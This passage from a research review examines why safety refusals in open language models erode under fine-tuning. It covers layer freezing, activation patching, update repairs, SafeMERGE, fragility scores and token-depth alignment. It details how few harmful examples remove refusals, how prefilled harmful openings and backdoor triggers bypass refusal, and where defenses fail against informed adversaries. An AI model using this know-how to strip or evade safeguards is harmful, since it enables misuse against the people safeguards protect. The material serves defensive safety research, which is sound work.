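| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 5.8 | 60.0 | 51.8 | 42.1 |

Freezing helped in every case, and the models scored about as well on ordinary benchmarks as they did without it. But the best results for Llama-2 required freezing about 72% of the units, which casts some doubt on the idea that a few components are enough. For Llama-3, Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers to save computation. Those layers cover almost all of the model's published safety range of layers 6 to 12, yet training on Dolly still raised harmful compliance to at least 42.1%.

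They also compared their method with freezing layers 6 to 14 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the published range of safety layers, with 28.1% of the weights frozen in both cases. After training on Alpaca, harmful compliance on HEx-PHI was 12.1% with the safety layers frozen and 8.2% with their own selection frozen. After training on school maths, the figures were 11.8% and 10.3%, compared with 17.9% when nothing was frozen. On AdvBench, however, harmful compliance after Alpaca training was slightly higher with the safety layers frozen (3.5%) than with nothing frozen (2.7%).

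The exact choice of what to freeze made little difference in some of these tests. Freezing 6.3% of the model, chosen by the safety-neuron method of Zhao and colleagues, gave 12.4% harmful compliance after Alpaca training. Freezing Li and Kim's 7% gave 12.1%, as did freezing the much larger block of safety layers. Part of the benefit may come from changing less of the model. Li and Kim reject this explanation because LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, did more damage than full fine-tuning. But LoRA can alter the output of every layer it is attached to, so freezing an equal number of randomly chosen units would be a better control.

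### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing layers protects refusal when a model is fine-tuned on openly harmful data. They first fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. After 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of harmful prompts, down from more than 90%.

They used activation patching to find where refusal could be restored. One layer at a time, they replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state with the original model's, both for the prompt and for every token of the answer, and recorded how often the patched model refused. The recovery depth is the lowest tested layer where patching produces at least half the refusal rate that patching the last layer does.

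Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, with layers numbered from 0, patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of prompts, patching layer 15 on 77% to 91%, and patching layer 18 on 90% to 93%. The average recovery depth ranged from 47% of the way through the model in Tülu-3-8B-DPO to 81% in Yi-1.5-9B. In all six models, this depth was the same after 50 harmful examples as after 100.

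A copied state could cause a refusal just by disrupting the answer. To check this, the researchers copied states the original model produced on a different prompt. States from harmless prompts never raised refusal above 10%. States from other harmful prompts restored about half of the refusals when copied at the middle layers and nearly all at layer 27. The patch therefore works because of what the state contains about the request.

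This result strengthens the argument for freezing. The fine-tuned model's upper layers had also changed, yet they still produced refusals when given the original state. If the lower layers were frozen, they would always supply that state, so refusal might survive.

### Freezing every layer up to that depth

Refusal did not last when Lee and colleagues froze every layer from the input up to roughly the recovery depth and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. The table gives percentages of harmful prompts, and the ranges cover three training runs.

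| Model | Layers in model | Layers frozen | Recovery depth, nothing frozen | Recovery depth, frozen | Refusal, frozen | Rated unsafe, nothing frozen | Rated unsafe, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0–17 | 15 | 27–28 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 32 | 0–15 | 15 | 17 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
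| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Refusal stayed at or below 4% in all of these runs, including repeats. Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B above the frozen layers, instead of LoRA matrices, gave the same result.

The recovery depth moved above the frozen layers in every model. In most, it moved only a few layers, but in Llama-3.1-8B it jumped to layer 27 or 28. Lee and colleagues varied how many of that model's layers they froze. With layers 0 to 5 frozen, the recovery depth stayed at 15, since training could still change the layers around that depth. With layers 0 to 23 frozen it was 29 or 30, and with layers 0 to 27 frozen it was at least 30. The total size of the weight change fell to 55% of its value without freezing, but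 the average change in each trainable matrix grew by 57%.

Copying states in the other direction, from the partly frozen, fine-tuned Llama into the original model, confirmed that the damage had moved. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this cut refusal from at least 93% to zero. States from a version trained on harmless data left refusal at 70% to 85%.

They also froze the safety layers published in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* for its four models. After training on 100 harmful examples, these models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful prompts, down from more than 92%. Freezing the same number of layers higher in the model preserved about as much refusal. These results are compatible with the original tests, which used data that did not directly train the model to comply with harmful requests.

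Freezing a middle band also lets the layers below it change, so the frozen layers may receive altered input. When Lee and colleagues allowed only the bottom four layers to change, refusal rates fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and Llama-Guard rated at least half the answers unsafe.

### Where freezing helps

Freezing works better when there are few harmful examples. After training on five, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 91% to 96% of harmful prompts with its lower 18 layers frozen, compared with at most 5% with no layers frozen and 16% to 24% with the top 18 frozen. OLMo-2-7B kept at least 95% refusal after 25 examples with its lower layers frozen. Freezing only partially protected Tülu and Qwen.

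A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to receive mostly harmless data with some harmful examples mixed in. The table shows refusal by Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 examples of this mixed data.

| Harmful share of the data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the frozen model also learned the customer's task nearly as well as the unfrozen one. Its loss on new examples fell from 1.94 to 1.52–1.56, compared with 1.44–1.53 when nothing was frozen. Freezing is therefore useful against accidental contamination, but it does little against someone who chooses the data, because that person can include more harmful examples.

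The experiment doesn't show that 5% is a safe limit for datasets of every size, because it can't separate the effect of the share of harmful examples from the effect of their number. Five percent of 100 examples is only five harmful ones, and the frozen model also withstood five when it trained on nothing else. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 5% would be 500.

With 100 harmful examples, freezing also had some benefit that refusal rates do not capture. Llama-Guard rated fewer answers unsafe in all six models, and the drop was largest in OLMo-2-13B. Across the frozen models, 30% of answers were neither recognisable refusals nor unsafe, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Most of these answers were fluent, and many repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical, which gives the user no real help. The benefit was small in Llama-3.1-8B, where at least 89% of answers were still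 unsafe.

The two OLMo models resisted much better when almost all their layers were frozen. With only the last two layers trainable, OLMo-2-7B still refused 33% to 50% of harmful prompts and OLMo-2-13B refused 71% to 78%. With one trainable layer, the rates rose to 66% to 73% for the 7B model and 90% to 96% for the 13B model, and Llama-Guard rated none of the 13B model's answers unsafe. The other four models refused no more than 13% in either condition, although Qwen gave almost no unsafe answers. It is unclear why the OLMo models differ. Training so few layers may also leave little room to learn a new task, as in the DPO runs of Zhu, Xie and colleagues that trained only the top layer.

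### Why restoring refusal and protecting it are different

Patching shows where restoring the original state is enough to bring back refusal in one fine-tuned model. Freezing layers during training produces a different fine-tuned model, with its damage in a different place.

For example, suppose the lower layers produce a harm signal s, the upper layers multiply it by w, and the model refuses when s × w is greater than 1. Initially s = 2 and w = 2, so the product is 4 and the model refuses. Harmful fine-tuning might reduce s to 0.2 and w to 1.9, so the product falls to 0.38 and the model complies. Restoring s to 2 raises the product to 3.8 and brings refusal back, so patching correctly locates the damage in the lower layers.

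Suppose the developer freezes the lower layers, which keeps s at 2. Training can reduce w to 0.2 instead, so the product falls to 0.4 and the model complies again. Restoring s would not help, because s never changed. The gradient for w is also proportional to s, so in this example a strong signal from the frozen layers makes w easier to change.

Other measurements support the view that recovery depth does not mark a fixed site of refusal. In the four models where Lee and colleagues tracked the weight changes, the bulk of the change was closer to the output with 100 harmful examples than with 50, but the recovery depth was the same. The last layers that wrote the refusal direction in the original model were above the recovery depth in two models and below it in two. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work on factual knowledge, where the layer in which tracing locates a fact is not the best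 layer for editing that fact.

These results generalise only so far, because all the harmful examples came from one dataset, the training used one objective, and only Llama-3.1-8B had the full series of frozen ranges. But the method failed in these conditions, and a freezing method that is supposed to stop deliberate removal has to work in at least this setting.

### Removing the largest directions of an update

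A developer who still has the original weights can compute exactly what fine-tuning changed and try to remove the harmful part. The decomposition that Jain and colleagues applied to safety training can also split this later update into directions, each with its own strength. Lee and colleagues deleted the two strongest directions from the update to every matrix that fine-tuning had changed, so this low-rank repair doesn't require choosing layers.

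After short fine-tuning runs that changed only attention, the repair restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models. Deleting two random directions never raised refusal above 26%, but those directions were usually weaker, so the difference could come from their size as well as their direction. Averaged over 12 runs, fine-tuning cut refusal on AdvBench from 95.5% to 1.0%, and the repair raised it to 94.0%. On HarmBench, the repair brought refusal back to 81.3%, compared with 88.2% originally. The repaired models refused under 1% of harmless prompts, so over-refusal does not explain the recovery.

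The repair was much less reliable when the training changed. When LoRA matrices were attached to the MLPs as well as to attention in Llama-3.1-8B, refusal after the repair averaged 85% for models trained for one epoch and 34% for those trained for eight. The repair restored no refusals against an adversary who knew about it.

A developer would also need to know when the repair has failed. The researchers built a detector based on how each update's strength was spread across its directions, and calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B. It caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs. Ten of the 11 it missed followed ordinary harmful fine-tuning that wasn't designed to evade the repair.

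It is hard to tell how much of the new task survives the repair, because two measures give very different results. In models fine-tuned on mixtures of harmful and harmless data, Lee and colleagues removed the fewest directions that would restore refusal. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they gave to reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their written answers matched those references. A customer who cares about the written answers could therefore lose most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

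Adding the refusal direction back to the model's internal states did not work well either. The best setting for Llama-3.1-8B raised refusal to only 37%. In Qwen2.5-14B, one setting restored it to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of harmless prompts, none of which it had refused originally.

### Merging or removing selected layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair only the parts of the update that seem to have drifted away from safety. They subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's, which gives a matrix V for each place where fine-tuning made a change. They then compare the fine-tuning update ΔW with its projection onto the outputs that V affects:

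C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cosine similarity of ΔW and CΔW

If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method mixes the update with one from a separate LoRA model trained on refusals:

merged update = α × (task update) + (1 − α) × (safety update)

Suppose safety training affected only the first of two outputs, and fine-tuning changes them by 3 and 4. The projection keeps the 3 and sets the 4 to zero, so the cosine between the update and its projection is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. This is below a threshold of 0.7, so the method merges the update. Changes of 4 and 3 would give a cosine of 0.8, so the method would leave that update unchanged.

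A weakness of the test is that it ignores sign. A change of −4 and 3 also scores 0.8, although it pushes the first output in the opposite direction. Djuhera and colleagues say the method catches updates that oppose the safety direction, but with this formula ρ can never be negative, so an update that exactly reversed safety training could pass. This may matter little with the harmless data they used in their experiments, but it could matter a great deal with harmful data.

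The table shows their results, as percentages, after fine-tuning on school maths. The first five columns of results show how often Llama-Guard judged answers to the DirectHarm benchmark unsafe. SafeLoRA is an earlier method that projects drifting updates instead of merging them.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety examples added to the data | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE | Maths accuracy, fine-tuned | Maths accuracy, SafeMERGE |
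|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 22.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

SafeMERGE removed most of the harm added by fine-tuning, with almost no loss of maths accuracy. In three of the four models, it left fewer unsafe answers than there were before fine-tuning, so the method must be adding new safety training as well as restoring what was lost. Simply including safety examples in the fine-tuning data achieved much of the same benefit, and matched SafeMERGE exactly in Llama-2. The main results do not include over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the merged models also refuse more harmless requests.

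The choice of what to merge mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues selected updates by distance instead of cosine similarity, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 17.4% of the time and its maths accuracy fell to 42.1%. But the method provides little evidence about depth. It merged 34 "layers" in the Qwen models, and Qwen-2.5-7B has only 28 transformer layers, so the count must refer to individual weight matrices.

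Lee and colleagues tested a projection similar to SafeLoRA on Llama-3.1-8B after harmful fine-tuning. At its strongest setting, it restored refusal to 80% to 96% after ordinary training. Shrinking the update to the same size without changing its direction restored refusal to only 28% to 78%, so the projection did more than weaken the update. But against informed adversaries, shrinking worked just as well. Both methods left only 8% to 17% of the update's size, which could also erase much of what the model learned from a legitimate task.

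Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct repair called Safe Pruning LoRA, which removes the LoRA layers that weaken safety. Removing the LoRA matrices from a layer returns its weights to their exact earlier values. They report that this improves safety and preserves the model's performance. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest a limit to this approach. The layers to restore depend on where a training run did its damage, so a list made for one run may not suit another.

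### Using layers to filter the data

Information from specific layers can also help a developer choose training data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), or LARF, identifies the layers most sensitive to safety and uses the model's internal states there to find examples likely to weaken refusal. It is meant for datasets that look harmless, where such examples are hard to spot by reading. Removing the examples it found reduced the loss of safety during fine-tuning.

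This filter avoids the main problem with freezing, which is that later training can work around the frozen layers. It examines the data before the weights change, so its layers only need to contain a useful signal. But it protects only models whose developers choose to run it, and it has to miss very few harmful examples, since ten can be enough to remove most refusals. Freezing might reduce the harm from the examples it misses. In Llama-3.1-8B, a filter that cut the share of harmful examples from 15% to 5% would bring the data within the range where freezing the lower layers still worked.

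## Predicting durability from a model's internal states

Freezing layers and filtering data help only developers who control the fine-tuning. Developers who release a model for download lack that control and would like to predict how easily later training will remove its refusals. A high refusal rate is a poor predictor of durability, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the model's internal states. If the layer depth of refusal matters for durability, predictions that use depth should be more accurate than those that ignore it.

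### How the Geometric Fragility Score works

The most direct attempt is the Geometric Fragility Score (GFS), published in June 2026. Computing it requires the aligned model, its base model and two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. It doesn't require fine-tuning the aligned model first.

At each layer, the method looks for a direction in the residual stream along which the aligned model's states vary much more than the base model's. It then multiplies three numbers and adds up the results over all L layers:

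GFS = Σ (ℓ / L) × |d_ℓ| × (1 − c_ℓ)

The first factor, ℓ / L, is relative layer depth, which rises to 1 at the last layer. The second, d_ℓ, is the distance between the averages of harmful and harmless prompts along the chosen direction, in standard deviations. If harmful prompts average 5 and harmless ones 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 2. The third factor shrinks a layer's contribution when the chosen direction overlaps heavily with the refusal direction at that layer. The overlap, c_ℓ, is the absolute cosine between the two directions.

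A higher score should indicate more fragile refusal. The score's developers suggest that a small harmless update may not easily erase refusal completely when the separation lies close to the refusal direction, but they call this an interpretation, not a proof.

The depth factor can change the score a lot. Take two four-layer models with an overlap of 0.2 at every layer. In one, the separations are 1, 1, 1 and 3, and in the other they are 3, 1, 1 and 1:

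(0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 + 1 × 3) × 0.8 = 3.6

(0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 + 1 × 1) × 0.8 = 2.4

Both models have the same total separation, but the first scores 50% higher because its largest separation comes last. The formula therefore treats late separation as more fragile. It also counts stronger separation as a sign of fragility, so a model that barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones would score close to zero and look durable. For this reason, the score only makes sense for models that already refuse well.

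The scale of the published scores is unclear. Starling-LM-7B-alpha scores 0.18, and its overlap at the layer of greatest separation is at most 0.23. If that layer were halfway up the stack, it would add at least 0.5 × 0.77 × d to the score, so d could be no more than about 0.47. The developers report peak d with chat formatting for five other models, and it ranges from 2.78 to 7.35. Either Starling separates the prompts unusually weakly, or the published scores include a step missing from the formula, such as dividing by the number of layers.

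That step would matter when comparing models with different numbers of layers. If separation and overlap are the same at every layer, a plain sum is proportional to (L + 1) / 2, which is 14.5 for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B and 24.5 for the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B. The 14B model would look much more fragile only because it has more layers.

### What the test found

The developers fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless examples. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, complied with 30% and 84% of harmful requests before this fine-tuning. The other five were safe at the start, and the table shows what percentage of 50 harmful requests each one complied with.

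| Model | Before | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 50 to 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 4 | 80 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gemma had the lowest score of the five models and ended with the lowest harmful compliance, as predicted. But a random ranking would also put Gemma last one time in five. Reducing that chance to 5% would require twenty models, with safety training lasting in only one of them.

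The prediction also holds only at the largest training size. Gemma complied with every request after 10 examples and still did so after 150, then regained some of its refusals. The best model was Qwen2.5-3B after 10 examples and Tülu after 25. The 68% figure is an average of three Gemma runs that ranged from 48% to 80%.

Three of the five models, Tülu and the two other sizes of Qwen, were added to check whether the result held beyond the original set. All three scored higher than Gemma and reached full compliance, as predicted. This is a weak check, however, because Gemma, the one model that behaved differently, was in the original set. A guess that every new model would reach full compliance would have been just as accurate.

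This test was also unusually severe for one using harmless data. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 100 harmless examples, it complied with only 4.5% of harmful requests, whereas here 10 examples were enough for 100% compliance. In the sample answers from Gemma, every reply after training opened with "Sure, here is", so the examples may have mainly taught the model to begin with a compliant phrase. Almost every model reached the maximum compliance rate, so the results can't show whether the score ranks those models correctly. Compliance varied enough to be informative only at five examples, where Tülu stood out.

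### Whether depth improves the forecast

The test doesn't show that the depth factor helped. Only Gemma had a different outcome, so any measure that separates it from the other models would have done equally well. Overlap with the refusal direction nearly separates it without the depth factor. Averaged over layers, this overlap was 0.33 in Gemma, 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.10 in Mistral-7B-v0.3.

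The developers attribute Gemma's low score to its overlap, but these averages account for only part of it. The factor (1 − c) would be 0.67 for Gemma and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, a difference of about 9%. The rest must come from weaker separation, separation at lower layers, or higher overlap in the layers that count most.

Their explanation of why overlap matters is also doubtful. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma at the layer of greatest separation, refusal fell only from 96% to 92%, which is within the margin of error. Removing the direction used in the score changed nothing. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the refusal direction cut refusal from 86% to 68%. The refusal direction supposedly makes Gemma durable, yet it seems to matter less for refusals in Gemma than in Qwen2.5-7B, which is less durable.

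It is hard to base a general score on depth because the separation peaks at different depths in different models. At their peak layers, the models from different families arranged the same prompts in similar ways, with CKA values between 0.68 and 0.88. But the way separation rose and fell from input to output was similar in some pairs of models and nearly opposite in others.

Prompt formatting can change where the peak falls. Given plain text without chat formatting, Mistral-7B-v0.3 shows its largest separation at layer 1 and another rise later. The early peak may be a side effect of the format. In a 32-layer model, the depth factor is about 0.03 for layer 1 and 1 for the last layer, so changing the format could change the same model's score considerably. The main ranking of 16 models used plain text, although people normally use these models with chat formatting.

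Giving every layer the same weight changes the ranking of the models. In the four-layer example, both models would then score 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. The developers still consider the score robust to the choice of weights. To show that depth helps predict durability, they would need to find that the depth-weighted score predicts better than the equally weighted one across models with a range of outcomes.

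Other measures of depth give no firmer support for the idea that depth predicts durability. The evidence on how early the refusal direction settles in looped models was inconsistent, and recovery depth varied widely among models that each lost nearly all their refusals after the same harmful training.

### Forecasts from disturbing the model

A researcher can also disturb a model slightly and see how soon its refusals fail. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes to all the weights of four chat models, scaled to the size of each layer's weights. Refusal held up while the changes were small and then collapsed abruptly, a pattern they call a safety basin. Their score, VISAGE, averages the safety margin over changes of up to half the size of the weights:

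VISAGE = average of (100 − attack success rate)

If a model refused every request until the changes reached 40% of the weights' size and refused none beyond that, it would be safe over four-fifths of the range and score 80.

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had a VISAGE score of 85.3, complied with 85.2% of harmful requests after ten examples and 95.4% after 100. Vicuna-7B, which had a score of 73.3, complied with 89.2% and 96.7%. The model with the higher score complied less often both times, as predicted, but chance alone would rank two models correctly half the time, and the differences were small.

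The score also depends heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the user's text. Removing it from one Mistral model lowered its VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8, a far larger gap than that between Llama and Vicuna. VISAGE does not use layer depth, so even a successful test would not show that depth matters.

*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to intervene on a model instead of only observing it. The researchers deliberately built fragile models that a fixed probe of internal states could not distinguish from their sturdier originals, but interventions on the models revealed the difference. GFS uses different features than that probe does, so it might have detected the fragile models, but nobody has reported testing it on them.

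*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) and *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* rank training examples by how much they are likely to weaken a given model's safety. In the second study, training Llama models on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples markedly shifted their internal states on harmful prompts, while training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked left those states close to the original. Developers can use these rankings to choose training data, but not to predict which of two models' safety training will last longer.

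*LoX* (2025) compares models by measuring how much of the safety information in the strongest directions of their weights remains after fine-tuning. Models that kept a larger share lost less safety. But this calculation requires the fine-tuned weights, and a developer who has those could test directly whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Why comparing released models cannot isolate depth

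Even if a score ranked many released models correctly, the role of depth would remain uncertain, because the models also differ in other ways. Google's Gemma-2-9B differs from the other four safe models in its pretraining data, its attention design and its training method, which included imitating a larger model. A rule that simply picked Google's model as the most durable would fit the results as well as GFS does.

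Model size is one possible confounder. Models with more layers tend to have more parameters, so a score that grows with the number of layers may partly measure size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and checked whether they began to behave badly on unrelated questions. Larger models did so more (a correlation of 0.67), but Peng and colleagues found wider safety basins in larger models. Both results suggest that size can affect fragility, and its effect may depend on the kind of change, though neither result measures how refusal survives harmless fine-tuning.

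The amount of safety data also affects durability. *LoX* trained versions of a model on different amounts of alignment data, then fine-tuned them all on school maths. Afterwards, the version aligned on 22,500 examples complied with 33% of harmful requests, and the one aligned on 65,600 complied with 15%. If more safety data also moved the separation to a different depth, a survey of released models would show a link between depth and durability even if depth had no effect.

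Correcting for the training method isn't simple either. The four highest GFS scores went to models trained only with DPO, which might reflect the method, the data used with it or the models developers chose to train that way. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84, so post-training seemed to help. In the Llama 3 family, the aligned versions scored higher than the base versions, most clearly at 1 billion parameters, apparently because they gave better answers to harmful requests, not because they refused less.

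Hossain and colleagues also found very little variation for a forecast to explain. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A score might still predict how much fine-tuning a model can withstand before it fails, or how it responds to milder changes, but it can't usefully rank models whose results after this tampering are so similar.

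A ranking based on one copy of each model could also change by chance if someone repeated the training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested 150 small models and found that the data recipe explained only about half of the variation in how often they failed to refuse jailbreaks. The rest came from differences between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that even trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety results.

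A better approach is to vary one thing within a single model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by changing the refusals it learned from. More varied opening phrases in those refusals could spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to disable by removing one. The model's size and pretraining stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference.

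The same design would work for depth. A researcher could train copies of one base model on the same refusals, letting only the lower, middle or upper layers change, and adjust the training until every copy refused equally often. The researcher could then fine-tune all the copies identically, repeat this with several random seeds, and measure refusal before the copies reached full compliance. If copies with refusal trained into later layers lost it sooner, the depth factor in GFS would have some experimental support.

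## Safety concentrated in the first words of an answer

Measures of layer depth have not reliably predicted how well safety fine-tuning lasts. Another possible explanation for why refusals are easy to lose is token depth, or how far into an answer the fine-tuning changes what the model writes. If it mainly changes how the model begins its answers, later training only has to change those first few tokens back.

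Qi and colleagues made the best-known case that safety is concentrated in the first words of an answer. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B to begin with an apology, most of its answers were safe. The same apology cut the Gemma-7B base model's share of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows a refusal, so safety fine-tuning can succeed by teaching it only how to begin one.

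### Measuring change token by token

To find out whether aligned models work this way, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base models at each position in an answer. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. Both models read the same instruction and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer, then predicted token k. The per-token KL divergence measures how far the two predictions differ:

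KL(k) = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to token v, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose only two tokens can come next, one that refuses and one that complies. At the start of the answer, the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80:

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.80) = 1.34

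Once the answer has begun to comply, the aligned model gives 0.10 and 0.90, and the base model 0.05 and 0.95:

0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.95) = 0.02

Safety training greatly changed the model's first prediction but barely changed a later one. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, where the predictions made with and without safety training diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on.

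KL divergence does not measure whether a change made the model safer, so the researchers also tested its behaviour. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it wrote its own opening. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and this rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

### Why a few training steps can undo refusal

The probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

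P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

If the two factors are 0.001 and 0.9, the product is 0.0009. Fine-tuning that raises only the first factor to 0.5 raises the product to 0.45, without teaching the model anything about the rest of the answer.

Harmful fine-tuning acts most strongly on those early tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were largest at the first few positions, because the aligned model had assigned compliant openings very low probability. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

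Harmless data also produced large early gradients. The aligned model usually opens a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many training examples go straight to the answer. After ten updates on dialogue summaries, 22.1% of answers to harmful requests were harmful, close to the 25.5% after more than 600 updates. Qi and colleagues suggest that these large early updates also disturb the openings of refusals. This is only a hypothesis, but it would help explain why the Dolly examples with very short answers did more damage to Qwen2.5-7B than those with moderate gradients.

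### Limiting change to the first tokens

If losing the opening is what removes refusal, protecting the opening should preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that multiplies the ordinary gradient at each token by a weight:

weight = 2σ(β × [ln p(aligned) − ln p(now)])

The two probabilities are the ones the original aligned model and the model in training assign to the example's next token. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the second probability rises above the first. A larger β makes it fall faster. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the weight drops to 0.02 when β is 2 but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

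The limit has no effect until the model has begun to change, so they also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after each kind of fine-tuning. The "total obedience" examples teach the model to describe itself as completely obedient.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, with warm-up | Token limits, no warm-up | Token limits, with warm-up |
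|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Total obedience | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor, with its trigger | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School maths | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

On the harmful examples, warm-up alone did nothing, while the token limits made a large difference and worked best with warm-up. On the dialogue summaries, warm-up alone gave nearly all of the benefit. Qi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the new loss, which holds for the harmful examples but not for the summaries.

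The position of the limits also matters. With a weak limit on every token (β = 0.1), training on the harmful examples still produced 86.2% harmful answers. A strong limit on every token (β = 2) cut this to 0.5%, but the model could hardly learn, reaching only 2.1% accuracy after maths training. Limiting mainly the first five tokens gave 37.4% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

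This is strong evidence that the opening tokens are important to how fine-tuning removes refusal. Like RefusalGuard, though, the method protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use it.

### Teaching a model to return to refusal

The other remedy extends safety further into the answer. Ordinary safety data contain almost no examples of a refusal that follows a harmful opening, because people do not naturally write them. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies them either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening that can be penalised.

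Qi and colleagues therefore built recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In these examples, they trained the model only on the refusal. They set k to 0 half of the time and to a random number from 1 to 100 otherwise. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples built from 256 harmful requests, together with harmless instructions and the model's own original answers to them.

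Changing the maximum length of the harmful starts in the training data changed how far into an answer the protection extended. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were harmful after forced starts of three lengths.

| Longest harmful start in training | 5 tokens forced | 40 tokens forced | 160 tokens forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
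| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

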